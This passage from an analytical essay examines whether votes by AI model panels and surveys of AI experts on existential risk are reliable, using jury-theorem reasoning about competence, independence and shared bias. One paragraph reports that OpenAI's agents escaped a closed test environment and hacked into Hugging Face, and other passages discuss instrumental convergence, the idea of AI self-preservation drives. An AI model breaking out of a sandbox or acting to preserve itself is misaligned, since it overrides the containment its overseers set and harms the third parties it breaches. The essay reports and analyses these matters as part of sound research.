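Several of the shared failures have plain causes. Some questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one concerned a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training. The models also tended to avoid options such as "none of the above", and one question contained an error. Adding models with the same gaps would not have fixed these failures. Manrique and colleagues suggest giving the models authoritative legal sources instead, which could raise their specific competence on the misleading questions.

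### When voting helped

Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, found a small gain from voting. They used three versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each speaker in recordings of American city council meetings as an official or a member of the public. One version received five fixed example clips, another received labelled clips of people who had spoken at about the same time in the meeting, and the third received audio of the speakers immediately before and after.

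The three versions were right for 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the 1,761 speakers that people had labelled, and their majority was right for 87.7%. The majority was clearly better than the two weaker versions, but it beat the best one by one percentage point, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.097). If the three had erred independently, their majority would have been right for about 94% of the speakers.

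All three votes came from the same model, which usually makes voting almost useless. Voting probably helped here because each version received different evidence about the speaker, like the doctors who each run their own test. The evidence was far from independent, though. For example, the third version also received labels that the second had produced.

A majority vote can add little even when the jurors are similarly accurate. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small language models to check students' answers against a reference solution, then formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. The jury's three members were almost equally accurate, and their majority would have been right about 97% of the time if their errors had been independent, but they mostly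 failed on the same answers.

Laddha and colleagues also let models criticise one another's verdicts over several rounds before deciding. No debating group did better than its strongest member alone. The researchers suggest that a confident but mistaken model can persuade one that was right, so discussion creates a new common cause of error.

### The average member or the best?

The table compares each vote with the average and the best member of the same panel. The averages for Kohli, Manrique and colleagues, Laddha and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues come from the published accuracies of the individual members.

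| Panel | Average member | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models on MNLI (Kohli) | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Fifteen models on Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Five models of similar size (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 31.9% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| Five models chosen to vote well together (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 61.0% | 86.8% | 83.2% |
| Best jury of three small models (Laddha and colleagues) | 89.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
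| Three versions of one model (Liu and colleagues) | 85.5% | 86.7% | 87.7% |

Every vote was at least slightly more accurate than the average member. The vote was less accurate than the best member wherever that member was at least ten points above the average, and as accurate or slightly more so where the lead was less than five points. Kurvers and colleagues found the same pattern for doctors. But a panel whose members are about equally good gains much from voting only if they also make mistakes on different questions. Of the panels described here, the radiologists came closest to doing so.

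The fair comparison for a panel's vote depends on what someone would use instead. A law firm with a good test of its own can find out which model is best at Colombian law and use that one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than each of the other 14 models, so its lead is unlikely to be luck. For that firm, switching to the vote would reduce accuracy, even though the vote is much more accurate than the average model.

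Without such a test, a user can't tell which member is best, and may choose badly by relying on results from another task. In Kohli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model on SNLI, beating the vote of the nine-model panel by 6.5 points. On MNLI, which has the same kind of task with different sentences, it was right 68.3% of the time, while the panel was right 72.0% of the time.

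## Are experts on AI risk more often right than wrong?

Researchers can measure a radiologist's competence because they eventually learn which patients had cancer. Nobody can yet check whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so we have to judge experts' competence on this question indirectly, using surveys of their beliefs and the shorter-term forecasts that have already turned out right or wrong.

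### What the experts said

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 participants. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). When asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", participants gave 1,321 answers with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

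The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, took place in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher.

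The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the LEAP panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 5% and the median superforecaster at 2.4%, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article (2026). The last row of the table covers a much smaller event that the panel also considered, taken from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

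| Who answered | Harm caused by AI | Period | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 5% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2.4% |
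| LEAP experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |

These figures are answers to different questions. People could survive and still permanently lose control of their future, which would count in the first two rows but not in the next two. Headlines about "catastrophe" can refer to smaller harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

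Small differences in wording seem to matter less for questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the 2023 survey used four versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey had a subtler problem. The Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would later say AI progress by 2030 had been rapid. The average expert expected 23% to say so, and the Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But an expert certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to describe it as rapid. A writer known as titotal pointed this out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Institute corrected the wording in its report, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

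### Who didn't answer

A response rate of 10% leaves a lot of room for error. If the people who didn't respond to AI Impacts' invitation would have given an average risk of 8%, the average for everyone invited would be about 9%, half the published figure. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That makes bias between those groups less likely, but worried researchers could still have been more likely to reply within each group.

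Self-selection might affect estimates of AI risk a great deal. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate for a similar question was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk* lists self-selection among the likely reasons for the difference from the AI Impacts survey, along with a change in the wording and the two years that had passed since that survey.

Selection could also lower the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. AI Impacts thinks its fourth survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to find respondents.

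### Probabilities are not votes

The jury theorem is about votes, but most of these experts gave probabilities. We could turn their answers into votes by choosing a threshold. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, so a majority would have voted yes at a threshold of 10%. Only 26% put it at 25% or more, so a majority would have voted no at a threshold of 25%. If the survey had asked whether the catastrophe will happen, at least 74% would presumably have said no, including many who think the danger is serious.

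Some survey questions are closer to votes, but they depend on values as well as facts. In the same survey, 34% of researchers preferred faster AI development, 34% preferred slower development and 29% preferred the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Two researchers who agree on every probability could still disagree about pace if one cares more about the benefits a delay would postpone.

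### When does an average approach the truth?

A theorem much like Condorcet's applies to numerical estimates. Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus an error. If the errors are independent, average zero and have a limited variance, the average estimate approaches the true value as the group grows. The requirement that errors average zero corresponds to the competence requirement in the jury theorem.

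Now suppose that everyone's estimate also contains the same shared lean *b*, perhaps because they all read the same persuasive book. If the individual errors have variance *σ*², then

> expected squared error of the average = *b*² + *σ*²/*n*

Adding experts reduces the error from their individual mistakes but not the error they share. Suppose 1,489 experts estimate a probability, with individual errors of about 20 percentage points and a shared bias of 8 points. The individual errors would move the average by only about half a point, or less than a fifth of a point with ten times as many experts, but the shared bias would still leave the average 8 points off.

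We can't tell from the experts' answers alone whether they share a bias. If everyone's estimate rises by 8 points, the differences between the estimates stay the same, just as a vote of 15 to 10 looks the same whether the voters are more or less likely than a coin flip to be right. Galton knew that his crowd's median was only nine pounds too high because he also knew the ox's weight.

In its fourth survey, AI Impacts asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2042. When the question was about every occupation being fully automatable, the median was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. If both questions have the same true answer, at least one median is wrong by 28 years or more. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so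 large, although differences in definition may explain part of it. Surveying more people would make both medians more precise but would not close the gap.

Averaging also works badly for very small probabilities, because estimates can't go below zero to offset the high ones. If the true risk is 0.1% and one expert in a hundred says 50%, the average is at least 0.5%, five times the true risk. The median avoids this problem, and in the AI Impacts surveys it was much lower than the mean. But the median is only right if half the experts' estimates are too high and half are too low, which nobody can check either.

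An event that will happen once or not at all has no obvious "true" probability. One answer is the probability that Dietrich and List's ideal observer would reach from the available evidence. Averaging experts' forecasts could at best recover that figure, which would still leave us uncertain about the outcome. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from the experts' own uncertainty. Averaging can cancel the disagreement if the errors are centred on the truth, but it can't remove the experts' own uncertainty.

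Language models show that close agreement can be misleading. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. If so, the models share any bias in those surveys, and asking another thousand models would only reproduce it.

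### No answer key

To measure a person's competence, we need a set of similar cases with known answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that competence depends on which set we choose. An AI researcher might correctly answer most questions about computer science, fewer about how companies will use AI, and hardly any about machines that surpass people at everything. The last set matters most for AI risk, and none of its cases has an outcome yet.

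Human extinction would also leave nobody to check the predictions made about it. Whenever people check, someone who has always predicted that humanity would survive will never have been wrong, however dangerous the world has been.

Waiting won't settle the matter soon. The median LEAP expert gives a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of 10% of the population by 2030, and the median superforecaster gives 0.1%. These forecasts are so close that reaching 2030 without such a catastrophe would hardly favour either group. Even reaching 2100 safely would favour the superforecasters' figures over the experts' by only 1.03 to 1.

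### Always answering "no"

A good record on rare dangers can mean very little. Suppose experts judge 100 possible catastrophes, only ten of which are real dangers. Experts who always answer "no" are right 90% of the time and miss every real danger. A larger group of them would do no better. The panel that rejected every exact temperature forecast, an instance of the disjunction problem, failed in the same way.

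Other people might recognise eight of the ten real dangers but also raise 18 false alarms among the other ninety. They would be right only 80% of the time, which makes them less accurate than the people who always answer "no". But if they err independently of one another, both when the danger is real and when it is not, the majority verdict of a large group of them would almost always be right in both cases.

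Even these better judges should always answer "no" if each wants to be right as often as possible. Only eight of their 26 alarms are correct, so an alarm means a 31% chance of real danger, and "no" is still more likely to be right. If all of them reasoned this way, they would vote "no" unanimously even when the danger was real, and the result would reflect none of what they knew.

Asking for probabilities preserves this information, since the same people would say 31% when alarmed and about 3% otherwise. Researchers often score such forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Over the 100 cases, someone who always says 0% averages 0.10, someone who always says 10% averages 0.09, and the better judges average 0.075. The score ranks them correctly, but the gaps are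 small, so it would take many resolved cases to tell these people apart reliably.

### How good have experts' forecasts been?

We have outcomes for some shorter-term forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares them with the forecasts. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

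| Result that AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

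Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On each of the four questions, the outcome favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this treats the results as independent. A single cause, such as faster general progress in language models, could explain all four, so the combined evidence is probably much closer in strength to that of one question.

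The experts had no such advantage on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps experts expect more of the technologies they study, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

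Individual forecasters did worse than a rule that predicts no change. The Institute explains that this rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so people scored well for saying "no", as described above. Combining forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat a rule that extends the current trend.

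Later forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a test of difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress, but adds that the test's questions change over time, so later scores could be lower. A reader objected that the jump looks larger than it was, because earlier models had together solved three of the 15 problems, though none had solved more than one alone, and GPT-5.2 solved five. This is a fair point about how much AI had improved, but the experts had forecast the score, which was far above what they predicted for 2026.

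The same thing happened in spring 2026 with a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of work for a human expert, before a system's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This increase was already more than 80% of the rise the median expert had forecast for the rest of the year.

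AI Impacts' surveys suggest a similar lean over a longer period. The median date by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, then 2059, 2047 and 2042 in later surveys. If people use their evidence well, they shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move, so repeated changes in one direction are a sign of a lean. Three changes are only weak evidence, especially since the respondents were different each time.

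### Do accurate forecasters worry more?

In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Worried and unworried participants forecast recent events about equally well, so their records give us no reason to trust one group over the other about long-term danger.

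This result doesn't mean that both sides are equally likely to be right about AI, because skill at two- or three-year forecasts may have little to do with skill at forecasting a whole century, or 38 questions may be too few to show a weak relationship. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but nearly all of those also concern ordinary events.

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why they disagreed. They included "concerned" experts, who gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics, mainly superforecasters, who gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap is little evidence of how common each view is. But 20% and 0.12% can't both be close to what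 the evidence supports, so at least one group shares a large error.

### Does it help to know how AI works?

There are good reasons to give technical knowledge some weight. Whether AI becomes dangerous depends partly on how fast it improves, and the experts in the tournament gave the progress that occurred more than twice as high a probability as the superforecasters did. It also depends on whether developers can make a system pursue the goals they intend, and people who have trained such systems know more than others about how those attempts can fail.

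The median LEAP expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. If experts have been underestimating progress, their overall estimate of 5% may therefore be too low by their own reasoning. But this inference relies on the 2% and 10% estimates, which nobody has tested either.

But a catastrophe also depends on what companies, governments and armies do. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. That is a political prediction, and building a language model teaches little about how parliaments react to accidents. Most respondents to AI Impacts' surveys aren't specialists in risk. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* points out that, by the 2023 paper's own account, very few of them had thought at length about AI's long-term effects. Geoffrey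 Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has put the danger at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

The researchers who ran the 2023 survey were cautious too, writing that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth" but can still be one important piece of evidence, as Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports. That seems about right. The experts know relevant things that most people don't, and the tournament's experts and superforecasters both forecast much better than educated members of the public. Neither fact shows that an expert is more likely than not to recognise a real danger from advanced AI, which is the competence the jury theorem requires.

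This evidence neither proves nor disproves that experts' competence on AI risk is above one half. Their low forecasts for programming tests don't show that they would misjudge a catastrophe, and accurate forecasts wouldn't have shown that they could foresee one. Anyone who claims that AI experts do better or worse than a coin toss on this question needs a record of resolved cases.

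## Are experts on AI risk independent of one another?

AI Impacts' fourth survey collected the views of 1,580 researchers. If most of them relied on the same argument, a hidden flaw in it could make most of them wrong, just as one mistaken witness can mislead jurors who never confer. AI experts have read many of the same texts and followed the same incidents, and many have had the same training. Identifying these shared influences is much easier than finding out how often they lead experts to the same error.

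### What AI experts have in common

Much of the worry about AI goes back to a few texts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces research on AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned their concerns into technical questions. Other disciplines draw on the same texts. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Growiec and Prettner give six reasons it is hard to make an AI system's goals compatible with human flourishing. They cite either Bostrom's 2014 book or a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for at least five of the six. One of these reasons is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable AI system a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Economists who take this idea from Bostrom will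 repeat any mistake in it, so their agreement with computer scientists who did the same adds little evidence that it is correct.

Experts also get the same news at about the same time. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, writes that until the breach he would have opposed forcing AI companies to slow down, but that OpenAI may now have to stop and fix its systems. People were right to treat the breach as serious evidence. But if it makes a thousand experts more worried, they are all reacting to a single event, and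 if that event was unrepresentative, they will all have overreacted.

Shared training can also lead experts to make the same errors. In a survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, every respondent knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. People trained to build AI systems may judge future systems by the faults of present ones, while those who come to the subject through philosophy may rely on thought experiments that real systems will never resemble. People with different approaches may also seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased decisions, and found that 83.1% of links between co-authors joined people in the same group. The groups are less separate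 than this suggests, though, because about half of the authors with two or more papers had worked on both subjects.

Employers can discourage experts from voicing concerns about AI or make it easier for them to do so. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about preparing to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter's aim (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), so their staff could sign it without opposing their employer.

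People also choose their work partly because of what they already believe. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind, whom thezvi quotes, took up AI safety because he believed that highly capable AI could go very well or very badly for humanity. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary is unlikely to make that choice, so we should expect safety researchers to be worried even if their research has given them no new reasons to be. A survey's result can therefore depend on which organisations are contacted. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which covered 44 people, notes that its estimates were about the fourth highest of some 15 sets. Among its respondents, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave much higher estimates than the rest.

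Experts also influence one another directly. The online post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests phrases for people who give a date for advanced AI, such as "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", which refers to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose 20 of 30 people repeat one researcher's date and the other ten work out their own. Even if the eleven original dates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the 30 answers have an effective number of only 2.2, because one date makes up two thirds of the average. Prominent scientists may listen to colleagues too. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says Geoffrey Hinton's independent estimate of the danger is above 50%, but he has also given a figure of 10% to 20%. If the lower figure allows for the opinions of less worried colleagues,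 a survey that includes both him and them counts their opinions twice.

### Tool or agent?

Field wanted to know why experts disagree so much about the danger of AI, and emailed 1,090 people, of whom 111 responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, at most ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from that fellowship.

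Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also said how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, before and after reading a short text chosen at random from four.

The answers formed two clusters. People who thought catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn them off if they misbehave. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". In the opposite view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who held the first view also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. Field defined this as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

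Field found these clusters by correlating answers to different questions, so they are clusters of opinions, not groups of respondents. Many people don't fit either description. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

The less familiar respondents were with ideas from AI safety, the less worried they tended to be. One of these ideas was scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. Among the roughly 25 respondents who knew it fairly well or better, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to be less inclined to believe that the risks are overstated, but the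 correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they disagree with it. But their scepticism could instead explain why they don't know it, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Some of the correlation may also come from the few safety researchers, who were both well read and very worried. The randomly assigned texts could have helped separate cause from effect, but they produced no clear change in opinion. That isn't strong evidence against Field's explanation, because the texts were short and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

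Even if Field is right, limiting a survey to experts who have studied the arguments about AI safety could raise both their competence and the correlation between their errors. These experts are probably better able to judge the arguments, just as a juror who has read the case file is better prepared than one who hasn't. But because they have all studied the same arguments, they are also more likely to make the same mistake.

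Field's correlations show that a person who agrees with one statement is likely to agree with another, but the jury theorem's independence condition concerns whether different people tend to be right on the same questions. To check it, we would need many questions with known answers, which Kohli had for the language models.

Agreement between experts doesn't show that their errors are correlated, either. Two independent experts who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, mostly because both are right. Two experts who are each right only 60% of the time also agree on 82% of questions if the correlation between their votes is 0.625. An observer who sees only the answers can't tell these pairs apart. On short-term questions, experts and superforecasters both underestimated recent AI progress, which looks like a shared error. We can't observe errors in their forecasts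 of catastrophe while the truth is unknown.

### A thousand respondents, twenty votes

Nobody has measured the correlation between AI experts' errors about catastrophe, but for modest values, the formula for the effective number of votes gives the following results.

| Respondents | Effective votes if the correlation is 0.05 | Effective votes if the correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
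| 1,000 | 19.6 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Both correlations are low compared with the 0.39 that Kohli found between language models on MNLI. Yet a survey of 1,000 people is equivalent to only about 20 independent votes at the first correlation and about 10 at the second, and surveying ten times as many people adds almost nothing.

Suppose experts give numerical estimates whose errors average zero, but each expert is typically off by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of 1,000 estimates is typically off by about 0.6 points. With a correlation of 0.05 between experts' errors, the average is typically off by about 4.5 points, and with a correlation of 0.1, by about 6.

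A larger sample reduces sampling error, the difference between what the respondents say and what the whole field would say. If 1,000 randomly chosen researchers answer a yes-or-no question, the result will usually be within about three percentage points of the field's opinion. With 10,000 it will be within about one point. A survey of every researcher would have no sampling error, but it would still include any error the researchers share.

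A single average correlation can also hide a division of experts into two camps. Suppose the camps are equally large, and 90% of the worried camp and 10% of the sceptical camp would say that advanced AI is a serious danger. The whole field is then evenly split. If 15% of the worried camp answer a survey but only 10% of the sceptical camp do, the worried camp makes up 60% of respondents, and 58% of the answers are yes. If the response rates are reversed, 58% of the answers are no. With thousands of respondents, either majority would look decisive, but it would result only from the difference in response rates.

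Field's figures show how this could happen. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with 3 as neutral. Academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. A survey of academics alone would therefore suggest that experts lean slightly towards agreement, while a survey with equal numbers from each group would average 2.42 and suggest that they lean towards disagreement.

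### What does a signature count?

An open letter lists only people who accept its text, whereas a survey also records those who say no. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* warn that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to create tools for pacing AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, although the headline of Gold's article suggests they do.

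The letter had 1,171 signatures at one point and soon passed 1,200. thezvi reproduces an informal count that compares the signatures with the number of employees each company has on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
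| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | about 4% |

The 96% who didn't sign may include people who disagreed, people who had no opinion and people who never saw the letter. To use the margin rule, we would need to know how many of them opposed the letter. If none did, the margin in favour is 1,095, and if all did, the margin against is about 24,000. So neither the number nor the share of signatories shows whether most employees support or reject the letter.

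The signatures are also unevenly spread across companies. Of the 1,134 signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list published by akrolsmir (2026), 533 worked at Anthropic and 267 were anonymous. Anthropic's employees may be more worried than Google's, or they may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had signed.

People who sign the same text can also have very different beliefs. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis. The wording is deliberately ambiguous, according to thezvi, who approves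 because it lets people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. This means we can't count the signatures as votes on how dangerous AI is.

An earlier letter had the same problem. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against existential risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, and heard from 37. Few of those they interviewed said they signed because they agreed with most of the text, and almost none had much hope of a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Many had signed to get the attention of companies, regulators or the public. The paper shows that even well-known experts sometimes sign statements they largely disagree with. But it is a student paper about a small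 group who chose to reply, so we can't infer from it how common such people were among the more than 50,000 signatories.

### Disagreement and unlikely agreement

One reply is that AI experts disagree too openly to be copying a single source. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun has put it below 1%. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work that led to today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are among the best-known people warning about AI, so whatever training and reading the three share has not led them to the same conclusion.

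The division of experts into camps is good evidence that they don't all merely repeat one another. It doesn't show that their errors are independent, because people within each camp can still err together. If everyone in a camp relied on the same argument, two camps would provide only about two independent judgments, however many people belonged to them. The camps could also share an assumption that neither questions.

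Agreement is more informative among people whose errors have different causes. By the margin rule, if two independent groups are each right with probability 0.7, their agreement gives odds of about 5.4 to 1 that they are right. If the groups always make the same mistakes, the odds are only about 2.3 to 1, the same as for one group alone.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, makes this argument about *Pacing the Frontier*. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that such agreement is striking in an industry with "many bitter rivalries". Competition does give each company a reason to reject a proposal that would help another, but the companies' interests are less opposed on this question than on most. According to experts Nolan cites, slowing down alone would put any company at a disadvantage, so all of them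 could benefit from rules that also bind their rivals. Some of the letter's signatories at different companies have also worked together. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, now at Anthropic, and John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Agreement may be better evidence when it comes from groups with different methods. Roytburg and Miller describe a long-running dispute between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. Many in ethics think that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, yet both groups broadly supported the 2023 call for a pause. But they may have had different reasons, so their agreement supports the claim that AI development needs more restraint more strongly than the claim that it could cause extinction.

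In Field's survey, only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The few respondents who worked in industry disagreed more strongly than the academics or the safety researchers did. An engineer whose employer profits from rapid progress has a reason to resent safety work, so the engineers' support for it is more convincing than a safety researcher's.

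### Is expert division a sign of an immature science?

According to the web page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the disagreement among AI experts also shows that their field is immature, because experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. Immaturity is usually reassuring, since people who don't understand physics can't build a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can train increasingly powerful systems without fully understanding what happens inside them or first settling the basic questions. On this argument, the experts' disagreement is no reason to feel safe and may be a reason to worry.

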